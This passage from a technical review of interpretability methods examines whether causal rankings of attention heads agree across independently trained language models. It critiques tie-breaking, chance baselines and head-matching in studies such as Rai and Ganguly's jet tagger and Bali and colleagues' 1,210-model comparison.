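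Sometimes the disagreement is due to a bug. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive and a correct implementation of head ablation in GPT-2 small, using the same inputs and head numbers but intervening at different points in the layer. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.11, and their top-five lists had no heads in common. Each head has its own block of coordinates only until the final matrix multiplication, which mixes the heads together. Code that zeroes a block after that point doesn't remove a head, but it runs without errors, so the mistake is easy to make.

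A buggy ranking of this kind could still have excellent split-half reliability. Basavaraj and Kumar check for such errors by rebuilding the heads' outputs from the saved attention weights and value vectors, then comparing them with the actual input to the final multiplication. In Pythia-160M, the relative error was 0.0002 with the correct layout and at least 1.39 when they deliberately scrambled it, for example by reversing the order of the heads.

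The search procedure can affect which heads are selected, even when the patching is sound. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) used two targeted procedures to select sets of heads for the same questions. The sets had a Jaccard overlap of 44%, and the shared heads made up 68% of the smaller set, so the procedures agreed on many heads but each also selected some that the other left out. For two control procedures that patched in random activations, the figures were 7.5% and 15%.

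Attribution patching also adds approximation error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a check that divides the size of the next term in the approximation by the size of the estimate. A ratio far below 1 suggests the estimate is accurate, and a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

### When ties create agreement

Breaking ties by head number can make two unrelated models appear to agree. In an invented example with eight heads per model, head 6 scores 0.7 and head 3 scores 0.4 in model A, while head 2 scores 0.8 and head 5 scores 0.3 in model B. The other six heads in each model are tied at exactly zero.

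| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in A, ties by number | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank in B, ties by number | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank in A, ties averaged | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rank in B, ties averaged | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

No head number is active in both models, yet breaking ties by head number gives a Spearman correlation of 0.36, while averaging the tied ranks gives −0.33. Breaking ties by number also gives a top-4 overlap of 0.6, compared with an average of 0.36 for two random sets of four, because both lists fill their empty places with low-numbered heads. If every head scores zero in both models, breaking ties by number produces identical orders and a correlation of 1, while averaging the ranks correctly leaves the correlation undefined.

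A shuffling test for the chance level can fail to detect this spurious correlation of 1. If a researcher ranks the scores and then shuffles the ranks, the shuffled correlations will be around zero, so the 1 will look highly significant. Shuffling the *scores* and ranking them again after every shuffle fixes this, because the all-zero models then have a correlation of 1 every time.

Matching heads by function doesn't help if the code breaks ties by each pair's position in the list, because both models use the same list.

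Exact ties are most likely with coarse measurements. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small gets 0% of answers right on the arithmetic task, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. On the copying task it gets 99.5% right, and an ablation can make it much less confident without changing any answers, though the change still shows up in log-probabilities. Low numerical precision can also cause ties. *HydraHead* (2026), which uses patching to decide which heads to replace with a more efficient kind of attention, computes its scores in fp16 because bf16, a coarser 16-bit format, can give distinct heads the same score.

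Sheng and Fu scored each head by counting the selected connections that ran through it, so heads could easily tie. Breaking ties at random reduced their overlap from 0.666 to 0.028. Their head overlaps between training seeds, which range from 0.53 to 0.95, used the same tie rule as the 0.666 figure, so they aren't good evidence that retrained models share heads.

When they instead ranked heads by measured ablation or patching effects, the average top-ten overlap between the dense and sparse models was 0.006. That amounts to one shared head across all nine tasks, about what chance predicts. But they paired heads by number, so even two models with the same circuit could have scored this low.

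In their random baselines, the overlap expected by chance depends on how the random groups are drawn. The dense and sparse models' top-ten groups of connections overlapped by 0.163. Random groups drawn with equal probability overlapped by 0.126, so the real overlap appeared better than chance (p = 0.04). When random groups were drawn in proportion to their scores, they overlapped by 0.155, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.32).

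Repeatability needs to be compared with a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu ran the extraction twice on the same model, the top-ten groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selection alone gave 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparse model. The order of the groups was more informative. On a measure that emphasises the top of the list, agreement was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 after shuffling. Sheng and Fu recommend that every study report its scoring rule, tie-breaking rule and random baseline.

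### What to hold fixed before blaming training

Before attributing a difference between two models to training, a researcher should rank both with the same kind of prompts, outcome measure, patching direction, replacement signal, token positions, averaging method, numerical precision and rule for breaking ties. For mean ablation, each model needs its own mean activations, computed on the same texts. Both models should also answer the prompts correctly, because a recovery score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is close to zero in a model that barely performs the task.

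In an early run on Pythia-160M, Basavaraj and Kumar found a correlation of 0.49 between a property of the heads and their effect on the loss. In a later run on the same model, the correlation was 0.19. They had changed several parts of the protocol between the runs and couldn't tell how much each change contributed to the difference.

With the settings fixed, the researcher can rank each model's heads on two separate halves of the prompts. If the halves correlate at 0.82 within model A and 0.78 within model B, the ceiling on the correlation between models is about 0.80. Suppose model A's ranking on one half correlates at 0.76 with model B's on the other. Dividing by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.95, so there is little sign that retraining changed the ranking. If the correlation between models is 0.50 instead, the corrected value is about 0.63 and prompt noise can't explain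 the gap. Poor head matching or a difference in self-repair still could, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second matching rule and a second type of ablation.

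## Do causal tests pick out the same heads in independently trained models?

The most direct test would be to train several small language models from different initial weights, patch every head in each one, match heads across models by what they do, and check whether their importance rankings agree more than they would by chance. No published study seems to have done this. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain more generally that researchers who find a circuit in, say, GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in a copy trained from another seed.

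Several studies come close to answering this question. Bali and colleagues retrained their models, but their stability measure compares attention patterns rather than causal importance. Sheng and Fu compared important heads across training seeds, but their tie-breaking rule could have inflated the overlap.

Three other studies combine several training runs with at least some causal testing. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and *Start Making Sense(s)*, both about small language models, the heads that stand out are in different layers in different runs. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small physics transformer five times and report that the same six heads, by number, ranked highest every time. Head numbers normally don't correspond across independent runs, so this match is not strong evidence of stability.

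### What did the seed change?

A result that holds "across five seeds" may come from a single trained model. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave one trained model, Pythia-410M, prompts made mostly of the repeated symbols B and C, and measured how the number of Bs affected its preference between two answer words. They then searched for a set of at most 12 heads that carried this effect, scoring each set by both ablation and patching, and ran the analysis with five seeds.

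In three of their four prompt formats, the order of the symbols was fixed, so every run used the same prompts and found the same heads. In the fourth, the seed determined how the symbols were shuffled, and the head sets from three of the runs had pairwise Jaccard overlaps of 0.56, 0.67 and 0.86.

Li and colleagues point out that the identical sets don't test stability over new prompts. The shuffled format is more informative. Its runs agreed strongly, since two random sets of seven heads out of 384 would overlap by only about 0.01. But if two separately trained models overlapped by 0.6 after matching, they might agree at least as well as one model's runs agree with each other.

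Fine-tuning comes closer to independent training. Some early work on pruning heads from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, fine-tuned the same released weights several times and compared which heads survived. The seed usually sets the data order and the initial weights of a small new output layer. Every copy starts with the same trained heads, so agreement by head number is meaningful. But it can show only that fine-tuning preserved the heads' roles, not that another pretraining run would produce them again.

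Comparisons between checkpoints have the same limitation. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues found that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints and model sizes.

| What differed between runs | Example | Do head numbers correspond? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or search only | Li and colleagues | Yes, it is one model |
| Fine-tuning | Early BERT pruning | Yes, the heads start out identical |
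| Training step | Checkpoints of one run | Yes, the heads share a history |
| Initial weights, perhaps also data order | *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, *Start Making Sense(s)* | No |
| A seed with unspecified effects | Rai and Ganguly | Only if the runs share initial weights or the code distinguishes the heads |

### Six models that learned the same task

*Spectral Probe-Circuits*, by Yongzhong Xu, comes closest to a direct test in language models. Xu trained six models, each with eight layers of 16 heads, using a different seed for each. The training data mixed simple stories with passages that contain a secret code, then filler text, then a prompt for the code, which is one of 512 words. All six models learned to give the right code.

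Xu did not ablate every head. To choose candidates, he measured how much each head's output at the question varied from one passage to another. The measure starts from the singular values of the outputs, which describe how strongly they vary along each of a set of independent directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the total squared singular values that belongs to direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

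$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

A head scores about 1 if it produces the same vector for every code. A head that retrieves the code produces a different vector for each code, so it scores much higher, around 22 in these models. In each model, Xu selected the four to six heads whose scores changed most during training as candidates, then ablated them as a group.

In one model, all four candidates were in the first layer. Xu reports that ablating them cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while ablating four other first-layer heads left it at the baseline. In the other five models, all the candidates were in the last three layers. The table gives these five models' accuracies after 4,000 training steps, or 2,000 for seed 271.

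| Seed | Candidates in layers 6, 7 and 8 | Accuracy | After ablating the candidates | After ablating first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | 0, 2, 2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 149 | 0, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 123 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 314 | 3, 0, 2 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Ablating whole layers gives the clearest comparison because it doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered or matched. In the model with first-layer candidates, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy by only about 0.02. In the seed-149 model, removing the heads in the same two layers lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.15. Permutation symmetry can't explain this difference, because it only reorders heads within a layer. At that point in training, the two models relied on different layers for the same task.

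In all six models, the candidate heads attended from the question to the place where the passage had stated the code, typically tens or hundreds of times more strongly than to other positions. So the same kind of head performed the task in every model, but a method that matches heads only within a layer would have found no counterparts for the four first-layer heads.

The table's last column is harder to interpret. Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 are the first-layer candidates from the remaining model, and ablating the heads with those numbers also lowered accuracy in three of the other five. But if the runs had independent initial weights, the heads with those numbers in another model are effectively four first-layer heads chosen at random. The drops may therefore mean only that first-layer heads matter in general, rather than that these particular heads take part in retrieval in most runs. To tell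 which, one would have to ablate other sets of four first-layer heads in the same models.

Head 13 in the last layer is a candidate in three of the six models, but this could also be a coincidence. The models have 0, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2 candidates among the 16 heads of that layer. If the heads were numbered at random, at least one head number would be a candidate in three or more models about a quarter of the time. The chance rises to about 40% if a repeat in layer 6 or 7 would have seemed equally notable.

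The candidate sets are also incomplete. The five models with late candidates have roughly 10 to 12 heads in those layers that attend to the code, about twice the number selected. In the seed-149 model, accuracy was 0.33 after ablating the five candidates and 0.15 after ablating all the heads in the last two layers. Two models could therefore use groups of heads that are more similar than their candidate lists, with a different subset crossing the threshold in each.

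The important heads also changed during training. In the seed-123 model, ablating the candidates after 4,000 steps lowered accuracy from 0.57 to 0.22. After 10,000 steps, ablating the same heads lowered it only from 0.998 to 0.992. In the seed-256 model, ablating first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 made no difference at 4,000 steps. At 10,000 steps, ablating them lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.61, while ablating the model's own candidates lowered it only to 0.81.

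At 4,000 steps, the seed-123 model got 57% of the answers right and the seed-149 model got 83%, so they were at different stages of learning the task. This could explain some of the difference in which heads mattered in each model. Comparing models at equal accuracy as well as at equal training steps would be fairer.

### Word-sense heads in Pythia

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". A head that attends from "lamb" to the adjective could supply the information that distinguishes the two meanings.

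Rivière and Trott measured a model's performance by how well the distance between its vectors for "lamb" in two sentences predicted how closely related people judged the two meanings to be. Distances from the main release of Pythia-14m explained about 15% of the variance in these judgments, and those from Pythia-410M about 52%. Two heads in layer 3 of the smaller model stood out because their attention to the adjective rose during training at about the same time as the model's performance.

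They then tested the two heads causally by setting their query and key matrices to zero. This makes every attention score equal, so the head still copies information from the text so far, but spreads its attention evenly over it. The test therefore measures whether it matters *where* the head attends. In a second version, they reset the two matrices to their values after the first training step. As a control, they did the same to the other two heads in the layer.

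In Pythia-14m, over the course of training, zeroing the chosen heads lowered explained variance by 0.03 more than the controls did, and resetting them lowered it by 0.05 more. These are sizeable drops for a model whose explained variance reaches only 0.15. In Pythia-410M, zeroing six selected heads lowered explained variance by an extra 0.001 on average, and there was no clear difference in the layer that performed best. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model, which has 16 times as many heads, may have several with overlapping functions.

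These ablations covered four of Pythia-14m's 24 heads, all in one layer, so they don't rank all the model's heads. A head in another layer might matter more.

Rivière and Trott repeated their attention and performance measurements on the nine additional runs of Pythia-14m, but ran no ablations. The timing was very similar in every run, with the largest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. If the split was five to four, only 16 of the 36 possible pairs of runs even have this head in the same layer.

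As in Xu's models, renumbering heads can't produce a difference between layers. But the evidence here is about attention, and nobody has shown that the layer-4 heads matter causally in the runs where they attend most. One of the two layer-3 heads in the main model mostly attends to the previous token, so a high attention score on "marinated lamb" doesn't guarantee that a head specialises in disambiguation.

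It is also unclear whether the initial weights alone caused the differences. Rivière and Trott say the runs had different initial weights but saw identical batches in the same order. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, report that the composition of the batches varied as well as the initial weights.

The main model's ranking also changed during training. Disrupting one of the two heads hurt performance earlier in training, and disrupting the other hurt it later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". If this shift happens at different speeds in different runs, the same heads could rank in opposite order in two models at a given step, then in the same order again later.

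### A physics transformer with the same heads every time

Rai and Ganguly's model classifies jets as coming from a top quark or from lighter particles. Jets are narrow sprays of particles from collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider. The model has about 1.3 million parameters and four layers of four attention heads, followed by two layers that combine the results into a classification. They trained it five times, with seeds 0 to 4. The five models scored between 0.9785 and 0.9800 on the area under the ROC curve, a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

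Rai and Ganguly set the output of each of the 16 heads in all five models to zero in turn and measured how much the logit difference between "top quark" and "background" fell, averaged over 5,000 top-quark jets. This is nearly the same as the experiment described at the start of the section, but it uses physics models, and ablation instead of patching.

The top-scoring head was head 1 in the first layer (1.49 ± 0.05), followed by head 3 in the second layer (1.47 ± 0.05). (Heads are numbered from 0 to 3.) The top six were heads 1 and 2 in the first layer, heads 0, 1 and 3 in the second, and head 3 in the fourth. Rai and Ganguly report that all five models had the same top six, with only the order varying. They take this as initial evidence that the circuit comes from the training objective and the data, not from the random initial weights.

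Even if the circuit has been identified correctly, independently trained models shouldn't agree on the head numbers, because the heads are exchangeable. Calculating how unlikely the match is requires knowing which renumberings of the heads this architecture allows.

Their appendix shows that the layers are linked. For each pair of particles, a small network turns quantities such as their separation and combined mass into four numbers, one per head, and the model adds these to the attention scores:

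$$A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{Q_i^{(\ell,h)}\cdot K_j^{(\ell,h)}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + U^{(h)}_{ij}\right)$$

The bias $U$ depends on the head $h$ but not on the layer $\ell$, so head 1 receives the same bias in every layer. As in T5, any renumbering of the heads must therefore be the same in every layer, which leaves 24 possible orders for the whole model.

All 24 orders are equally likely in each run, provided the bias network also starts from exchangeable random weights.

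Only one of the renumberings reproduces the reported set of six heads, and it leaves every head's number unchanged. Head 2 must keep its number because it is the only head missing from the second layer's set, and head 3 must keep its number because it is the only head in the fourth layer's set. The first layer's set is heads 1 and 2, so head 1 must keep its number too. Head 0 is then also fixed, because only its own number is left.

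So suppose that five independent models all contain exactly the same circuit. The first can have any numbering, and each of the other four matches it with probability 1/24. All five match with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{24}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{331{,}776}$$

Without the shared bias, there would be 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 possible sets of six heads with the same number in each layer, and the probability of a match would be about one in 85 million. If the five models' circuits could also differ, a match would be even less likely.

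The ± figures are equally hard to reconcile with random numbering. The study also reports summed scores for pairs of heads, which imply that three of the second-layer heads score about 1.50, 0.74 and 0.64, and the fourth scores lower. If the numbering were random, the score for each head number would vary among these four values from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5. Rai and Ganguly report ± values between 0.050 and 0.056 for every head in the model.

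If heads are numbered randomly in each run, averaging by head number over enough runs would bring all four heads in the second layer to the same score, around 0.7 to 0.9. Biderman and colleagues point out that a study across seeds implicitly treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise. Averaging attention heads by number discards the differences that identify the important head, unless the heads have been matched across runs first.

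### How could the head numbers agree?

The seeds may not have changed the initial weights. Rai and Ganguly call the models independent, and their argument about random initialization makes sense only if the starting weights varied. But their description of the training doesn't list what each seed controlled. A program can draw the initial weights from one fixed seed and shuffle the data with another that changes between runs. Data order alone would still give the five models slightly different accuracies, as they have here. In that case, the result would show that head roles stay the same when the order of the training data changes, but not whether they stay the same when the initial weights change.

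Alternatively, the heads may have been reordered to match the seed-0 model before averaging, though the paper doesn't describe such a step. This would be a valid method, and the six heads would then agree by function instead of by number. But readers would need to know whether the reordering used the importance scores, since sorting by importance creates agreement on its own.

The code might also distinguish the heads from the start, as ALiBi's fixed slopes do. The jet model's biases are learned, but initializing the bias network's four outputs to systematically different values would have a similar effect. The published formula doesn't suggest such an initialization, but ruling it out would require checking the implementation.

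Finally, the five sets of measurements might not have come from five separate models, since evaluation scripts can load the same saved weights more than once without producing an error. The nearly uniform spread would be consistent with this. Heads that do almost nothing vary as much as the most important ones, which suggests that much of the variation has a source common to all the heads, such as the set of jets or the baseline from which every score is calculated, though it doesn't establish which.

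No published work shows which explanation is right. Luck also remains possible, though it would produce this result only once in 331,776 times. The simplest check is to compare the five models' initial weights. If only the trained weights survive, one can measure how similar each head in one model is to each head in another. If the models share a starting point, heads with the same number should be much more similar than other pairs. Another test is to renumber the initial heads and bias outputs of one run and repeat it with everything else unchanged. If the numbering is arbitrary, the most important head should move to its new number.

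The study's other tests can't substitute for these checks. Rai and Ganguly patched the six heads individually only in the seed-0 model. When the heads are ranked by the absolute size of their effects, the patching and zero-ablation rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.66. The patching scores are also fragile because the average logit differences in the clean and corrupted runs are only 0.068 apart, and the recovery score is divided by that gap.

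Rai and Ganguly also ablated the heads in pairs, which could reveal duplicates. For all four pairs within a layer, the joint effect equals the effect of ablating just one of the two heads, to within rounding. Removing heads 1 and 2 in the first layer together lowers the logit difference by 0.732, the same as removing head 2 alone, although removing head 1 alone lowers it by about 1.51. Rai and Ganguly interpret the small joint effects as redundancy. But if either head could do the job alone, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The results are consistent with ablating the second head in a layer having restored the first head's output. Pairs in different layers don't show this pattern. Someone should rerun the same-layer ablations and confirm that both heads' outputs are zero at the same time before using the results as evidence about duplicate heads.

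## Do independently trained models develop the same kinds of heads at the same depth?

Few researchers have ablated heads in retrained models, but several have recorded where the heads attend. Attention patterns give some idea of whether heads in one model have counterparts in another, and comparing the importance of matched heads means little if many heads have no counterpart. But the patterns don't determine how much the output depends on a head, so they can't settle whether two importance rankings agree.

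Retrained models usually develop the same kinds of heads at similar times in training. The layer where those heads appear is less predictable, and heads in the middle layers match least closely across models.

### Comparing 1,210 models

The largest of these comparisons is by Bali and colleagues, who trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style model from scratch. Twenty-four are small and cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and the Adam or AdamW optimiser. They trained 50 models of each small configuration, each on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations have 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, and differ from each other in optimiser. For these, they trained only five models per configuration, each on 9 billion tokens. Models with the same configuration started from different random weights, but Bali and colleagues don't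 specify whether the data order also changed.

A head's stability is the average best-match similarity described earlier, measured on 100 prompts. Bali and colleagues calculate it for one "anchor" model per configuration, so each result describes how well the other 49 models (or 4, for the largest size) match the anchor.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again near the output. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. With either optimiser, the least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through.

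An average of 0.70 could mean that a head has a mediocre match in every other model, or that it has an excellent match in half of them (0.95, say) and a poor one in the rest (0.45), perhaps because it formed in a different layer there. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across all layers, stability rose only slightly and most of the best matches were still in the same layer, although those of middle-layer heads spread more into neighbouring layers. Heads that formed in another layer therefore probably explain little of the dip, though they could explain low scores for particular heads.

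### Is the dip in the middle layers real?

Bali and colleagues don't report a chance level, and one of their results suggests that it varies between layers. When they compared each head with the others in the same layer of the same model, heads in the early and late layers closely resembled their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive. Stability was also higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

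If the heads in a layer all look alike, each will match well with almost any head in that layer of another model. Suppose the best match between unrelated heads averages 0.90 in layer 1 and 0.40 in layer 5 (these numbers are invented). Measured stabilities of 0.95 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5 would then both be halfway between chance and a perfect match. The two layers would agree equally well relative to chance, despite the large difference in their raw scores.

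Attention to the first token could easily produce a high chance level of similarity. If two heads both put 90% of their weight on the first token and each puts the other 10% on a different token, their cosine similarity at that position is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, even though the 10% where they differ may be the only part that carries useful information.

One way to check is to compare a head's similarity to its best match in another model with its similarity to the most similar other head in its own model. If the two similarities are about equal, the match may reflect only what all heads in that layer have in common, unless the two heads in the same model are duplicates.

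Best-match pairing can also pair three previous-token heads in the anchor with the same head, and all three then get a high score. Two heads with matching attention patterns can also have patching scores of opposite signs, if both attend to "fox" but one raises the logit for "fox" and the other lowers it.

Longer prompts lowered stability sharply, especially in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts of 50 words down to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words. Tokens in a GPT-style model can't attend to later tokens, so the attention pattern over the first five words is the same in every version. The fall in stability must therefore come from the words that the longer versions add. Those words have more positions to attend to, so the lower baseline similarity of longer prompts may explain part of the fall.

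### Does weight decay make heads more reproducible?

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Bali and colleagues trained their Adam models without it and their AdamW models with it set to 0.1. Heads were clearly more stable with AdamW in attention-only models of every depth and in 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but only slightly more stable in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, barely changed. A training choice can therefore change how well a model's heads match those of other runs with almost no effect on how well the model predicts text.

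The 12-layer comparison is weaker evidence about weight decay than the comparison of smaller models, which used the same learning rate and batch size with both optimisers. The 12-layer models used a learning rate of 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so either the learning rate or weight decay could have caused the difference. There are also only five 12-layer models per group.

Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because they had found that layers with larger query matrices tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query matrix size and head stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96, with a median of −0.69. Two-layer configurations add little because a correlation across two layers is always 1 or −1. Each of the 18 correlations covers only 4 to 12 layers, and both quantities could vary with depth for unrelated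 reasons. Query matrix size is also an imperfect measure, since smaller keys can offset larger queries.

Smaller weights could raise stability without making the heads' functions any more alike. Suppose two heads each prefer a different one of ten tokens, giving it an attention score 2 points above the others. After the softmax, the cosine similarity of their patterns is

$$\frac{2e^2 + 8}{e^4 + 9} \approx 0.36$$

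If the query and key weights both shrink by 30%, the advantage falls from 2 points to about 1, and the similarity rises to about 0.82. The two heads still prefer different tokens, but they are less selective. Weight decay could therefore make all heads, even unrelated ones, look more alike. Ruling this out would require showing that AdamW raises similarity more for matched heads than for mismatched heads in the same layer.

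### A steadier residual stream

Models whose heads differ could still add similar totals to the residual stream. Bali and colleagues compared the residual stream after each layer's attention step and found it consistently more stable than the heads, with either optimiser. They suggest this helps explain why retrained models make similar predictions despite having different attention patterns.

They measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two models' tables. CKA and the cosine similarity of attention patterns are on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 doesn't necessarily indicate closer agreement than a cosine similarity of 0.7.

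CKA can also be high by chance when the vectors are long and the inputs few. For random vectors and the simplest, linear version of CKA, the chance level is approximately

$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of inputs. The residual stream in the small models has 512 dimensions. With one vector for each of 100 prompts, two completely unrelated random representations would score about 512/612, or 0.84. Bali and colleagues used a different version of CKA, and real activations tend to vary along fewer directions than random ones, so the chance level in their experiment could be quite different. But the finding that the residual stream is *more* stable than the heads needs a chance level for both measures.

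### Are the unstable heads important?

In their one causal measurement, Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero in each anchor model and recorded how much perplexity rose on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in later layers. A negative correlation means that removing a head tends to raise perplexity more when the head has weaker matches in other models.

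The paper interprets this as evidence that unstable heads matter much more in later layers than in earlier ones. Correlations within layers can't establish that. Suppose that in an early layer, removing a stable head raises perplexity by 6 and removing an unstable one raises it by 5. In a late layer, the increases are 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation between stability and importance changes from positive to negative, but the unstable head in the early layer is still 25 times as important as the one in the late layer. In a summary for ICML 2026, Bali and colleagues claim only that unstable heads are relatively more important "in some deeper layers", which fits the evidence better.

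Even that is tentative, because correlations between two unrelated quantities measured on eight heads have a standard deviation of about 0.38, and a single head with an unusually large effect can determine the sign. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that unstable heads' attention varies because the model's output doesn't depend on it. Leaving poorly matched heads out of a comparison between rankings could remove some of the most important heads.

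This experiment ablates heads in only one model per configuration, so it can't show whether a head and its match are equally important. However, Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their models, so someone could ablate the heads in the rest and correlate the scores of matched heads. For the 8-layer configurations with 8 heads per layer, that means ablating each of 64 heads in 50 models, or 3,200 passes over the test prompts, which should take little compute for models this small.

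### Previous-token heads form on schedule

Following one kind of head avoids having to find a counterpart for every head. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott followed previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He gave each model sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and calculated every head's average attention to the preceding token:

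$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on token $i-1$ when processing token $i$. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 1.

Strong 1-back attention emerged after around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at all four model sizes. In larger models, it tended to begin slightly earlier, rise faster and reach a higher peak. Trott correlated the curves of each model's highest score over training. The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

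These correlations are bound to be fairly high because every curve starts low and then rises, but 0.99 is still informative. If the score jumped from zero to its final value at the 12th of 16 checkpoints in one run and at the 13th in another, the correlation would be only 0.86. The real runs therefore seem to agree on timing to within about one checkpoint, although this is not very precise because the checkpoints just before the rise are at steps 512 and 1,000. The curves also follow whichever head scores highest at each checkpoint, so they don't show whether the same head scores highest throughout.

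Bali and colleagues trained their small models on two billion tokens in total, about as many as Pythia had seen after 1,000 updates. Their batches held about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 2 million for Pythia, so their training took roughly 390,000 updates. It is therefore hard to say which stage of Pythia's training their finished models correspond to.

The layer in which 1-back heads formed varied more than the timing. In Pythia-14m, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and heads in later layers generally attended less to the previous token. Trott also divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one. This measure gave the same timing pattern but different results for layers, so the findings about depth depend partly on how one defines a 1-back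 head.

*Start Making Sense(s)* also found the split between layers 3 and 4, but the two results aren't independent. Both studies used the same nine runs of Pythia-14m, and in the main ambiguity test the clarifying word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, as in "marinated lamb". A previous-token head would score highly on both measures, so the two studies may well have found the same heads.

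Trott didn't ablate any heads and acknowledges that attention alone doesn't establish what a head contributes to a model's predictions. The results therefore suggest that retrained models develop previous-token heads at about the same time, but don't show that those heads are equally important.

### Four models with the same circuit

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four training runs of an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads and 3 million parameters. The runs differed in their initial weights and data order. An earlier study of the same models had identified several of their heads by function. The current-token heads in the table attend mainly to the token the model is processing. Heads are numbered from 0 to 7.

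| Run | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |

All four models have previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. This agreement is expected, because the induction circuit needs two layers and these models have only two.

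The head numbers agree about as often as expected by chance. If two runs have $a$ and $b$ heads of the same kind in a layer of eight, random numbering would give them $ab/8$ numbers in common on average. The expected total over all six pairs of runs and all three kinds of head is 4.0 matches, and the table contains four. This is what we would expect from permutation symmetry in independently initialised models, and it makes the identical head numbers in Rai and Ganguly's five physics models look even stranger.

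The number of heads with each function also differs across runs. Runs 1 and 4 each have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while runs 2 and 3 have one of each. One of run 1's induction heads therefore has no counterpart in run 2, and one-to-one matching handles such cases badly.

Wang and colleagues don't patch these heads. They measure susceptibilities, which estimate how a head's weights affect the prediction of a particular token in a text. They sample many small random changes to the model's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. They then estimate whether the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token by more than average. Leaving out some technical details, the susceptibility is

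$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta L_{\text{head}},\; \ell_{\text{token}} - L\big)$$

where $\Delta L_{\text{head}}$ is the rise in overall loss from changing the head's weights, $\ell_{\text{token}}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the overall loss. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it works against the prediction.

Each token gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues plot 260,000 tokens in two dimensions, placing tokens with similar susceptibilities near each other. Renumbering the heads doesn't change how similar two tokens are, so plots from different runs can be compared without matching heads. The four plots look very similar. Word endings, repeated patterns and long runs of spaces occupy similar relative positions in each, although the heads that perform the functions behind them have different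 numbers across runs.

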